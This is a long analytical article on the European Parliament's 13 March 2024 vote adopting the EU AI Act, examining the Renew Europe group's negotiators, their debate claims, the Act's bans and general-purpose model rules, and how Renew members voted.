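# The European Parliament's final vote on the AI Act in March 2024 and the part of the Renew Europe group

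## What Parliament was asked to approve in March 2024

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a European Union law that regulates artificial intelligence according to the risk it poses. The European Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers AI used in particular settings, such as software that filters job applications, and the large general-purpose models that chatbots run on.

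Two Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) led Parliament's work on the law as co-rapporteurs. Brando Benifei, an Italian, belonged to the centre-left S&D group, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian, belonged to the liberal and centrist group Renew Europe (Renew). Renew has claimed a good deal of credit for the law. In Renew Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a statement on Parliament's draft of May 2023, the group's negotiator Svenja Hahn saw "a clear liberal handwriting" in the text. MEPs approved a different version in March 2024, after months of negotiation with the member states' governments.

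### A finished deal and a single vote

Article 294 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) sets out how most EU laws pass. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers from the member states sit, must then agree on it. At first reading, Parliament adopts a position and sends it to the Council. If the Council approves, the law passes in Parliament's wording.

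If the Council disagrees, it adopts its own position and a second reading begins. MEPs then have three months to respond, and they can reject or amend the Council's text only with a majority of all members, including those absent. If the two sides still disagree, a conciliation committee has six weeks to agree on a joint text. If it can't, the proposed law fails.

Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission usually try to settle a law early, through closed talks known as trilogues. Under Rule 74 of the rules of procedure then in force (European Parliament, 2023), the rapporteur led Parliament's team, and each political group could send its shadow rapporteur, the MEP who follows and negotiates a law on the group's behalf. A provisional deal went first to the committee responsible, which accepted or rejected it in a single vote, and then to the full Parliament.

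The chairs of the two committees responsible for the AI Act, internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) and civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE), put the whole negotiated text into a single amendment, number 808, to the Commission's proposal. According to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2024), "No other amendments were tabled." MEPs therefore had to accept or reject the text as a whole. They could not, for example, vote for the bans and against the rules on general-purpose models.

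Under Rule 59 (European Parliament, 2021), a provisional agreement has priority and is put to a single vote, but a political group or enough individual MEPs can ask Parliament to vote on amendments instead. If Parliament had rejected the agreement on 13 March, the President would have set a new deadline for amendments, and the law could still have passed. Either course would have put the agreement with the governments at risk. The resolution in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) cites a letter of 2 February 2024 in which the Council's representative undertook to approve Parliament's position, and that undertaking depended on the text the two sides had agreed. A vote in favour is therefore good evidence that an MEP preferred this package to reopening the talks, but weak evidence of what the MEP thought of any one article.

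Two days before the vote, Agence Europe (2024) reported that MEPs would decide on a provisional version of the text, which the EU's legal linguists had yet to translate and correct.

### Renew Europe and its negotiators

Renew is a group of national parties that at the time included Renaissance in France, the Free Democrats (FDP) in Germany and Tudorache's small party REPER in Romania. It had 102 of Parliament's 705 members, counting those absent on the day, according to the voting record in *Artificial Intelligence Act* on HowTheyVote.eu, a site that compiles official data. That made it the third-largest group, after the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) with 178 and S&D with 140. The two larger groups together were 35 seats short of a majority. Renew, which sits politically between them, could supply the missing votes or side with one against the other, as it did with S&D against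 the EPP over facial recognition in public places.

Renew Europe had worked on AI before the Commission proposed the Act. In October 2020, Stéphane Séjourné of Renaissance steered a report on AI and intellectual property through the legal affairs committee (Renew Europe, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). Three Renew members matter most for the Act itself.

Tudorache was co-rapporteur for LIBE. He and Benifei drafted Parliament's report and led its side in the trilogues, which gave him more influence over the text than anyone else in Renew. But a rapporteur negotiates for Parliament as a whole and has to keep a majority behind the result, so not everything he obtained can be attributed to the group.

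Hahn, of the German FDP, was the group's shadow rapporteur in IMCO. Her job was more partisan because she represented Renew's position. In May 2023, she named stronger regulatory sandboxes as one of her priorities. In these schemes, companies develop and test new AI under a regulator's supervision.

Karen Melchior, a Danish MEP, coordinated Renew's members on the legal affairs committee, according to OpenForum Europe's *Karen Melchior*. In *AI Act*, she describes herself as the group's lead negotiator on the law in that committee. Legal affairs was one of five committees that gave an opinion on the Act but did not lead on it, so her post carried less leverage than the other two. Her emphasis also differed from Hahn's, and Renew's position on the Act had to accommodate both. She says she campaigned for bans on predictive policing and emotion recognition, and for a citizen's right to an explanation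 of decisions made with AI.

### From the Commission's proposal to the plenary

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, and the Council unanimously adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). Parliament's IMCO and LIBE committees adopted a draft mandate in May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, as announced in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*.

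Straight after the June vote, Tudorache asked Parliament to send the file back to committee for negotiations, and Parliament agreed, as the minutes in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) show. Trilogues began the same evening. The referral kept Parliament's first reading open for nine months, and amendment 808 then replaced the entire June text.

Negotiators reached a political deal on 8 December 2023, after a final round of talks that lasted more than 37 hours. The member states' ambassadors in Brussels, who prepare the Council's decisions, approved the final text on 2 February 2024, a step noted in DataGuidance's *EU*. Parliament's IMCO and LIBE committees approved it on 13 February by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

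### Banned and high-risk uses

The text that MEPs adopted, which the Council of the European Union annexed to its note on the vote, runs to more than 400 pages in that format. It applies to any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its seat. For most AI the duties depend on the use. Article 5 forbids AI that:

- manipulates people by subliminal or deceptive techniques into decisions that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm;
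- exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way;
- scores people on their behaviour or personality over time, where the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting;
- predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- builds facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV;
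- infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorts individuals by their biometric data to infer such things as race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation;
- identifies people live and at a distance in public places for law enforcement, outside a short list of exceptions.

Several of these bans are narrower than their usual names suggest. The word "solely" in the ban on "predictive policing" lets the police use software that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, where verifiable facts already link that person to it. Live biometric identification stays lawful for three purposes: finding missing persons and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious offences from a fixed list. A member state must first pass a law that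 allows it, and each use needs authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In urgent cases, the police may request that authorisation up to 24 hours late.

High-risk systems are the category below the banned practices, and companies may sell them if they meet certain requirements. Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk if it is part of a product, or is itself a product, that already needs an outside check under product safety law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes software that scores a person's creditworthiness and tools that help officials examine asylum applications.

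According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, published on the day of the vote, high-risk systems must assess and reduce risks, keep logs, be transparent and accurate, and allow human oversight. Providers must also document the system and sign a declaration that it conforms. However, a system on the Annex III list does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement itself, but must write down its reasons and register the system. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

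Article 50 adds transparency duties that apply whether or not a use is high-risk. People must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Anyone who deploys a deepfake must disclose it, though the rules are lighter for art and satire.

A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since added two prohibitions to the AI Act and deferred its high-risk rules, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

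### General-purpose models and systemic risk

Rules for general-purpose AI models work differently, because a model with thousands of uses cannot be classified by its use. Parliament announced in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, that its committees had included rules for these models in their amendments to the Commission's proposal.

Article 53 requires a provider of such a model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give usable information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers who release a model under a free and open licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the first two requirements unless the model carries systemic risk.

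Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The legal definition requires the risk to be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Since regulators can hardly test every model against that definition, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total (ten million billion billion elementary calculations).

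Crossing the compute threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider whose model crosses it must notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less training compute, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. The drafters anticipated this and told the Commission to amend the figure when necessary.

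A provider whose model falls into this class has four further duties under Article 55:

- to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing such models;
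- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Until there is a formal European standard, providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. If they do not comply, the AI Office can ask them to take measures, up to withdrawing a model from the market.

Parliament's own version of June 2023 would have required suppliers of general-purpose AI to assess and mitigate risks and to register their models in an EU database before release, according to Agence Europe. The December deal kept risk assessment only for the top tier. In its press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Parliament still credited its negotiators with securing the stricter duties for this tier.

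### What the Act leaves out

Article 2 excludes AI systems that are placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. A system that also has civilian uses remains subject to the Act for those uses.

The other large exclusion covers research, testing and development on a model before its release, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. These exclusions fit poorly with the rules on systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, and the duty to notify the Commission can arise as soon as a provider knows that its model will meet the criterion, which may be well before release. It is therefore hard to tell from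 the text MEPs approved how much the Act requires of a company that trains a very capable model and keeps it in-house.

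## How Tudorache and Renew presented the Act

Parliament debated the AI Act on 12 March 2024, the day before the vote. Speeches could no longer change the text, so members defended the deal, claimed credit for parts of it or said what they had failed to get. Tudorache, as co-rapporteur, spoke near the start and again at the end. Four other Renew members spoke in between: Hahn on behalf of the group, Melchior, Dita Charanzová and Fabio Massimo Castaldo.

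### The debate of 12 March

According to Parliament's verbatim record, Tudorache began by thanking the Commission for proposing the law when nobody else was considering one. He also thanked the shadow rapporteurs, who had worked more than 3,000 amendments into a single mandate. He said he would have thanked the Council too, but it was not there.

He then made the claims that he and Renew repeated all week. He said the EU had "forever attached" its fundamental values to the concept of AI and nudged the technology towards a future in which humans control it. He called the Act "the starting point for a new model of governance built around technology". He also said AI would push Europeans to rethink education, labour markets and warfare, which he described as work beyond the Act.

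Tudorache set out three tasks for the years ahead. The EU had to make its new digital laws work together in practice. It had to connect its AI Office with the equivalent bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom, first as a "strategic triangle" and later as a wider network, so that governments could respond jointly to unforeseen developments. It also had to use all its diplomatic weight to export its rules.

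Tudorache ended the speech by discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he said Europe needed to prepare for. He said an AI more intelligent than a human being would open up "infinite possibilities" but also raise ethical, moral and "even existential questions". He called the Act "a first answer to those questions" and said governance would have to adapt to further leaps in AI. Speaking as a parent, he said the law made him more confident about his children's future.

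Hahn was less content. She measured the Act against three demands she had made three and a half years earlier: promote innovation, strengthen civil rights and harmonise the single market. She welcomed the internationally compatible definition of AI, the regulatory sandboxes and the clear division of responsibilities between companies. But she warned that big technology companies could bear the remaining bureaucracy and unclear wording more easily than small ones. On civil rights, she said Parliament had been unable to overcome the member states' opposition to a ban on real-time biometric surveillance and had obtained legal hurdles instead.

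Melchior praised the Act's balance between innovation and rights, then spent most of her one-minute speech on the Danish government. The government had just announced that Denmark needed a regulatory sandbox for AI, which she thought sounded remarkably like the one in the Act. She complained that governments claim European successes as their own and blame the EU for whatever they dislike.

Charanzová spoke almost entirely about opportunity. She said AI would be the next industrial revolution and could help fight cancer, and that Europe should not hold it back out of fear. She accepted that AI, like every innovation, carried risks, but was sure it would make people's lives safer. Castaldo compared AI to a new step in human evolution and praised the Act's risk-based approach. He also counted biometric facial recognition among the uses the Act bans, which is hard to reconcile with Hahn's earlier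 remarks in the debate or with the exceptions in Article 5.

In closing, Tudorache asked whether the Act balances protection and innovation, whether it protects citizens well enough against the technology and its abuse, and whether it can cope with the speed of change. He answered "absolutely, yes" to all three, citing help for business, safeguards against mass surveillance, and additional prohibitions concerning elections, migration and border management. The claim about additional prohibitions is mostly wrong, because the Act lists a number of election and border uses as high-risk, which means it allows them under conditions. Cornelia Ernst of the Left group had complained in the same debate that the Act lacked bans on AI in migration and border control.

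### Is the Act secured for the future?

"Absolutely, yes" also does not fit easily with Tudorache's opening speech, in which he described the Act as only a first answer. He may have meant that the EU can update the law without starting again. He argued roughly this in an interview with Rodriguez Martinez and Carnevali in *Meet the Europeans behind the world's first AI regulation*, a Euronews podcast article published after the vote.

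He gave two reasons there. The first was that the drafters made the obligations technology-neutral, so a duty to be transparent stays relevant however complex the algorithms become. This fairly describes most of the rules for high-risk systems, which require logs, documentation and human oversight without prescribing how the software must work. However, a duty can stay relevant and still become harder to fulfil, for instance if the person overseeing a system can no longer follow its reasoning. The rules for the most capable models are also not fully neutral, since they presume systemic risk from the amount of computation used in training.

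The second reason was Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. Tudorache said the drafters had deliberately left it open so that new uses "can always be added". That claim is too strong, because Article 7 allows the Commission to add uses only within the eight areas the annex already covers. A risky use in any other area would need new legislation. A list of uses also doesn't help much with a model whose danger lies in its general capabilities, so the Act needed separate rules for such models.

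### Fundamental values and human control

In Renew Europe's press release on the vote, Tudorache called the link between AI and fundamental values "perhaps the most important accomplishment" of the Act. The text gives this claim a good deal of support, since it bans some practices and gives people a right to complain about AI systems and to receive explanations of certain decisions based on high-risk AI. His word "forever" is harder to support, because Parliament and the Council can amend the Act like any other EU law, and did so in 2026.

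The claim is weakest where the state uses AI. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Greens/EFA group, told the chamber that the Act meticulously regulates how to introduce a high-tech surveillance state instead of protecting people from one. Amnesty International's adviser Mher Hakobyan, quoted in Brussels Signal's *'Digital enforcer' Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act*, said that the Act offers "only limited protections to impacted and marginalised people". Breyer's description leaves out the limits on police use, including court authorisation. But Hahn, who had negotiated for Renew, conceded the main point about live biometric surveillance, and the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

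The phrase "humans are in control of technology" has a narrower meaning in the law than in the speech. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. This is useful protection for someone like a job applicant whom a program has ranked last. Article 14 does not apply to AI outside the high-risk category, and it does not address whether people can keep control of a very capable general-purpose model.

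At a press briefing before the vote, Tudorache said companies had lobbied heavily to keep their models closed to inspection, but argued that transparency was the only way for authors to find out whether a developer had trained on their work, according to Digiday's *European Parliament passes landmark AI legislation with AI Act vote*. But the Act requires developers to publish only a summary of their training content, not a list of works, so a novelist may still not learn whether a particular book was used. France had also obtained a reference to business secrecy in the copyright recitals, which are part of the Act's explanatory preamble, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*.

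### A model of governance, and its export

The text supports the modest claim that the Act is a starting point for a new model of governance. It gives the EU a regulator for the most capable models, a panel of scientists that can alert the regulator, and the power to fine companies. Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible for the law, told MEPs that the AI Office would sit within his services at the Commission. Juan Fernando López Aguilar of S&D hoped that it would become a separate European agency with its own power to impose sanctions. The Act could not create the transatlantic network that Tudorache described, because that depends on decisions in Washington and London.

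Renew had global ambitions for the law well before the vote. In *Safe and innovative AI rules a world premier made in Europe* (June 2023), the group said it had taken care to make the regulation "tailor-made to become global standard". On the day of the vote, it posted on X that the Act "sets the global norms". Tudorache was more careful and presented setting global norms as a task for the next Parliament. According to Roccia's *A view from Brussels*, Benifei shared the aim of promoting the EU's approach abroad.

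The Act influences companies abroad mainly through access to the EU market. Foreign companies must comply to sell there, but they can treat customers elsewhere differently. Privacy experts told Digiday that the law could raise standards globally if AI companies adopt it as a worldwide benchmark, but it is far from certain that they will. Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP who had negotiated the Act for his group, doubted the whole approach. He said in the debate that such a law would suit a leading AI nation, which the EU is not, and warned against becoming the world's parking-ticket authority.

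Tudorache's remarks on education, work and war are more accurate, because he presented these as issues the Act does not settle. In an interview quoted in ETF's *The Artificial Intelligence Act*, a newsletter of the EU's training agency, he said he expected AI to revolutionise education "with good and bad consequences" and wanted a public debate about it. The Act regulates particular tools in schools and workplaces, such as software that marks exams or sorts applications, but does not address what pupils should learn once AI can do their homework or how many jobs will disappear. In December 2023, Benifei had also said that the Act did not settle the issue of employment, and asked for a separate law on AI at work, in the S&D Group's *S&Ds lead the way to world's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence*.

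The gap is wider still on warfare, since the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the week of the vote, the news site Euractiv devoted a podcast episode, *AI Act voted in Strasbourg, military security issues omitted*, to the concern this was causing. Tudorache named warfare as a subject for later but did not say what rules he wanted.

### Advanced AI and loss of control

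No Renew speaker argued that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or that people could lose control of it, and only Tudorache came close. His "existential questions" might refer to human extinction, but he did not say how it could happen. Since "existential" followed "ethical" and "moral", it may mean only that such AI would unsettle our idea of what humans are for. When he spoke of control, he presented it as something the Act had helped to secure. The other four Renew speakers did not raise the subject. They talked about innovation, small companies, surveillance and relations with national governments.

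The press releases did not mention AGI either. In Renew Europe's, Tudorache looks forward to "an era of discovery, progress, and unlocked human potential". The European Parliament's quotes him on labour markets and warfare. Together, they make a case for the Act based on rights, trust and competitiveness.

Members of other groups voiced similar or stronger concerns about powerful models. Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens/EFA called the Act an attempt "to control the future developments before they control us". His colleague Kim Van Sparrentak wanted mandatory testing for all large language models, whereas the Act requires it only for the largest. Benifei said Parliament had held firm on the safety of the most powerful models. Tudorache was unusual in mentioning AGI by name, but Renew did not press hardest for rules on advanced AI in this debate.

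The Act goes further than the speeches. Recital 110, which explains the rules on systemic risk, refers to possible problems in controlling models and keeping them aligned with human intent. It also mentions models that could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals guide how regulators and courts read the articles but impose no duties themselves. The binding duties are in Article 55.

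"A first answer" is therefore a reasonable description, provided that one does not expect too much of it. The Act does not require a company to get a licence before training a powerful model, and it sets no level of capability at which development must stop. In Renew Europe's statement on the night of the December deal, Tudorache had gone further and said that the rules for large models were "ensuring they don't present systemic risks to the Union". No provision in the Act can ensure this. Providers must assess and mitigate such risks, but some may remain afterwards.

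### Who secured the rules on foundation models?

In its press release on the vote, Renew Europe also claimed a "crucial role" in securing the rules for foundation models. "Foundation model" was the usual term in 2023 for what the Act calls a general-purpose AI model. Renew had made similar claims before, though not always as strongly. In June 2023, Tudorache listed "reasonable but important rules" for such models among the group priorities that Parliament's text reflected. Renew Europe's campaign page *Securing the digital age* lists the rules among the group's "biggest wins".

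There is good evidence that Parliament was responsible for the rules on general-purpose models. Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission's proposal had none and that Parliament added an article with a long list of obligations. In the debate, Breton called the rules an initiative of Parliament, its rapporteurs and its shadow rapporteurs, and he had no obvious reason to give away credit that the Commission could have claimed.

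In October 2023, Tudorache told Euronews (2023) that negotiators were looking for technical criteria to decide which foundation models the law should cover, and that any definition would include models such as ChatGPT. A month later, he called this the "most difficult" remaining issue and spoke of "strong forces at play", according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. He wanted to avoid regulating these models too much or too little.

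It is harder to show that Renew as a group was crucial. Petar Vitanov of S&D told the chamber that "we included foundation models in the scope of the regulation", referring to Parliament as a whole. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) reported that in November 2023 Voss publicly rejected a proposal to leave such models to self-regulation. In the EPP Group's *New EU rules for Artificial intelligence allow for innovation and regulate risks* (2023), Deirdre Clune, another EPP negotiator, argued that rules for foundation models could foster trust and attract investment. Because the three largest groups all supported the rules, none of them can claim to have secured the rules alone.

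S&D made an even broader claim in its statement on the day of the vote, *World's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence becomes a reality*, whose full title credits S&D with the law as a whole. The group also took credit for bans, workers' rights and the labelling of AI-generated content. It did not mention foundation models, so it did not contradict Renew on that subject. But both groups claimed credit for the ban on predictive policing, and both left out how narrow that ban is. Further to the right, Kosma Złotowski of the ECR group told the chamber that stronger sandboxes had been an ECR priority, and Renew claimed those too. Such statements are good evidence of what a group wanted voters to associate with it, but not of who changed the text.

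A more specific problem with Renew's claim is that the French government spent the end of 2023 trying to remove the binding rules, and President Emmanuel Macron's party, Renaissance, sat in Renew. Stéphane Séjourné led the Renew group from 2021 to 2024 and had been secretary-general of Renaissance since 2022, according to his CV on the European Parliament's website. He became France's foreign minister in January 2024.

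The dispute became public in November 2023, when France and Germany asked negotiators to withdraw the planned approach to foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting early. Macron told a start-up event on 17 November that the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to AFP's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023). Two days later, Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reported on a joint paper by the three governments. They wanted codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* explained that companies would face penalties only after repeated breaches.

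The French and German governments had companies of their own to protect, the start-up Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Cédric O, who co-founded Mistral and had been Macron's digital minister until 2022, led its lobbying. According to Foo, who covered the talks for Reuters, both companies lobbied their governments on the issue.

The December deal kept binding duties, and Macron criticised it three days later, saying of the plan, "I think it's not a good idea" (Brussels Signal, *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says*, 2023). France held out until the end of January. By then Germany had agreed to support the text, after the FDP, Hahn's party and another member of Renew, dropped its objections. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU countries give crucial nod to first-of-a-kind Artificial Intelligence law* that the German digital minister, Volker Wissing, had found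 himself isolated and that his change of course shifted the balance against France. France then accepted the deal after obtaining the wording on business secrecy and regular updates of the threshold for systemic risk, and its economy ministry told Agence Europe, "We have been heard".

Two of the main national parties in Renew's political family resisted the rules from government, which undercuts the idea that the family ensured them. The group's statements on the deal and on the vote do not mention this. The resistance does not show that Renew's MEPs worked against the rules, since a party's ministers and its MEPs often disagree. Hahn defended the December agreement on general-purpose AI on commercial grounds, arguing that European companies could build safe systems on models such as ChatGPT without taking on unnecessary burdens themselves. S&D had a similar problem with its ministers, because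 the Social Democrats led the German government that signed the joint paper.

Tudorache seems to deserve more of the credit than Renew, and he shares it with Benifei and negotiators from several other groups. They secured binding duties, and the code of practice is only a way to comply with them. On scope, they gave up much of what Parliament had asked for in June 2023. *France seeks to split AI Act delay from changes* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the French government was looking for allies to reopen more of the Act.

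## How Renew's members voted on 13 March 2024

Of Parliament's 705 members, 618 voted on the AI Act: 523 for, 46 against and 49 abstaining. The table gives each group's totals, compiled by HowTheyVote.eu. The last column shows the percentage of voting members who supported the law, counting abstainers as voting.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
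| EPP | 153 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 97% |
| S&D | 129 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 99% |
| Renew Europe | 80 | 2 | 7 | 13 | 90% |
| Greens/EFA | 58 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 91% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 38 | 8 | 13 | 9 | 64% |
| Identity and Democracy (ID) | 41 | 1 | 11 | 6 | 77% |
| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 | 8 | 14% |
| Non-attached members | 20 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 56% |

Only The Left opposed the law as a group. Even the far-right ID group mostly voted for it. Renew supported it strongly but was less united than the EPP or S&D, and about as united as Greens/EFA.

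Thirteen Renew members missed the vote on the Act. Twelve of them also missed the votes immediately before and after it, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024), so they were probably away for reasons unrelated to the Act.

### The nine dissenters

Two Renew members voted against the law, Abir Al-Sahlani and Emma Wiesner, both of the Swedish Centre Party. Six of the seven who abstained were German: Svenja Hahn, Andreas Glück, Michael Kauch, Moritz Körner and Jan-Christoph Oetjen of the FDP, and Engin Eroglu of the Free Voters. The seventh was Yana Toom of the Estonian Centre Party. MEPs had two weeks to register a correction to their vote, and none of the nine did.

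The split followed national parties more than countries. Every FDP member who voted abstained, and both members of Sweden's Centre Party voted against. But Karin Karlsbro of the Swedish Liberals voted for the law, as did Andrus Ansip and Urmas Paet of the Estonian Reform Party. This suggests some of the nine followed a party line, though the roll call cannot prove it.

Five of them (Al-Sahlani, Hahn, Körner, Oetjen and Toom) had voted for Parliament's own draft in committee on 11 May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023). The document lists 83 votes in favour, one fewer than Parliament announced. Fourteen Renew members voted for the draft that day and none voted against. Ansip, Dita Charanzová and Morten Løkkegaard abstained, but all three voted for the final law.

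Renew had doubters on both occasions, but they were different people. The December deal may explain the change. It loosened Parliament's limits on facial recognition, which gave members who cared most about surveillance a reason to withdraw support. It also cut back Parliament's rules for general-purpose models, which gave members who feared overregulation a reason to support it. This is a guess about motives, though Charanzová's enthusiastic speech on 12 March fits it.

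The form of the vote also mattered, because in March 2024 members voted only once, on the whole package. When the full Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, members first voted on individual amendments and parts of the text, so an MEP could oppose one provision and still support the whole. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists 28 such votes, ten of them on Article 5, which contains the bans. Across Parliament, the final law received 24 more votes in favour than the June draft and 18 more against, while abstentions fell by 44.

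Al-Sahlani, Wiesner and Toom did not speak in the debate, and there seems to be no explanation of their votes on record. Al-Sahlani and Toom had backed the May draft, so they may have disliked something that changed in the negotiations, but it is unclear what. Wiesner did not vote in committee, so there is even less evidence of Wiesner's reasons. Some Swedes in other groups also withheld their support, with two EPP members abstaining and two ECR members voting against.

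The Germans' abstentions are easier to interpret, thanks to Hahn, but the same six had also abstained in the previous vote, on the European Media Freedom Act. Their position on the AI Act may therefore partly reflect a wider unease about new EU legislation.

### Why did Hahn abstain?

Hahn abstained, although she was Renew's shadow rapporteur in IMCO, had helped to negotiate the law and had spoken for the group the day before. Renew Europe's press release on the vote did not mention her abstention. It quoted her as saying "we achieved important successes", among them the sandboxes and the definition of AI that she had praised in the debate.

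In the quote, she said she had wanted "an even more innovation-friendly regulation", but that it mattered that developers now had a legal framework. The quote did not include her sharper objection, which was about facial recognition.

That objection went back at least to May 2023, when the ALDE Party (2023), the European liberal party of which Hahn was a vice-president, published her reaction to the committee vote. She called Parliament's proposed ban on biometric surveillance in public "a liberal win" and compared such surveillance to China's. She also credited liberal pressure with keeping general-purpose AI out of a blanket high-risk category. Negotiators kept much of what she wanted for business but not the ban.

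By January 2024 Hahn was openly attacking the text. She said it let police use facial recognition on recordings without a court's approval, and that this had not been part of the early December deal. Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'*, which relays reporting by Politico, dates the change to the full legal text that the Council, then under Spain's presidency, drafted by 22 December. According to the news service Table.Media, Hahn found it "unspeakable" that the Spanish presidency had departed from the agreement on crucial points.

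This is one negotiator's account, and neither report gives Spain's answer. The governments had wanted such powers. In a trilogue document that Henning published in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*, member states asked for biometric analysis of video recordings, emotion recognition and the automatic sorting of people by ethnicity. But the document does not show what the negotiators agreed in the final hours. A political deal leaves much of the legal wording for later, so both sides may have remembered the same compromise differently.

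Hahn's complaint did not persuade many colleagues to reopen the deal. Clark (2024) reported in *EU's AI Act passes crucial parliament vote* that Parliament's two lead committees approved it in February, a month after she went public, by what IMCO chair Anna Cavazzini called an "overwhelming majority".

Neither her speech nor the press release explains the abstention. Most plausibly, she valued the legal framework but could not endorse the surveillance rules. The FDP was also in an awkward position, because its digital minister had just helped secure Germany's support for the text. Voting against it would have repudiated the minister, and voting for it would have been hard to reconcile with what Hahn had said in January. A large majority was assured, so abstaining carried little risk for her.

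### The dispute over facial recognition

The Act's ban on live identification by the police does not cover later searches of recordings. The Act classes those searches as high-risk and allows them under the conditions in Article 26.

When the police use such a system to search for someone suspected or convicted of a crime, they must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. A court can grant it, as can an administrative authority whose decisions bind the police and are open to judicial review. If either refuses, the police must stop and delete the data. They do not need authorisation to first identify a potential suspect if objective and verifiable facts link that person directly to the offence. On a plain reading, officers with a camera image of a burglar can match the face against a database without authorisation, but they need it to trace the burglar through other footage.

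Article 26 also forbids untargeted searches that have no link to an offence, a threat of one, criminal proceedings or a missing person. The police may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

Parliament's position of June 2023 was much stricter. According to Pingen (2023), in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*, it banned searching recordings except to prosecute serious crimes, and then only after a judge had agreed. The final text does not limit searches to serious crimes and allows late authorisation. Hahn's description of "no court approval" is therefore right about first identifications and about countries that choose an administrative authority, but too sweeping for the provision as a whole.

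She also complained to Netzpolitik.org that it was hard to tell whether an analysis would count as live or retrospective, a remark repeated by Galaxus, a retailer's online magazine. The Act counts identification as live if it happens without "significant delay", and includes short delays so that the police cannot evade the rules by waiting a moment. Her complaint is fair, because the Act does not set a limit in minutes. Since the rules on live use are far stricter, it matters a good deal how regulators and courts interpret that phrase.

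In March 2024 Parliament approved rules on live identification close to those it had rejected in June 2023. The EPP had wanted to allow it for roughly the three purposes that the final Act permits, but MEPs voted down all of the group's amendments, Agence Europe reported. Renew sided with S&D, Greens/EFA and The Left in the debate. Even then, Tudorache was less absolute than Hahn. He defended Parliament's draft as "balanced" because it let the police use biometric identification with a court's explicit authorisation.

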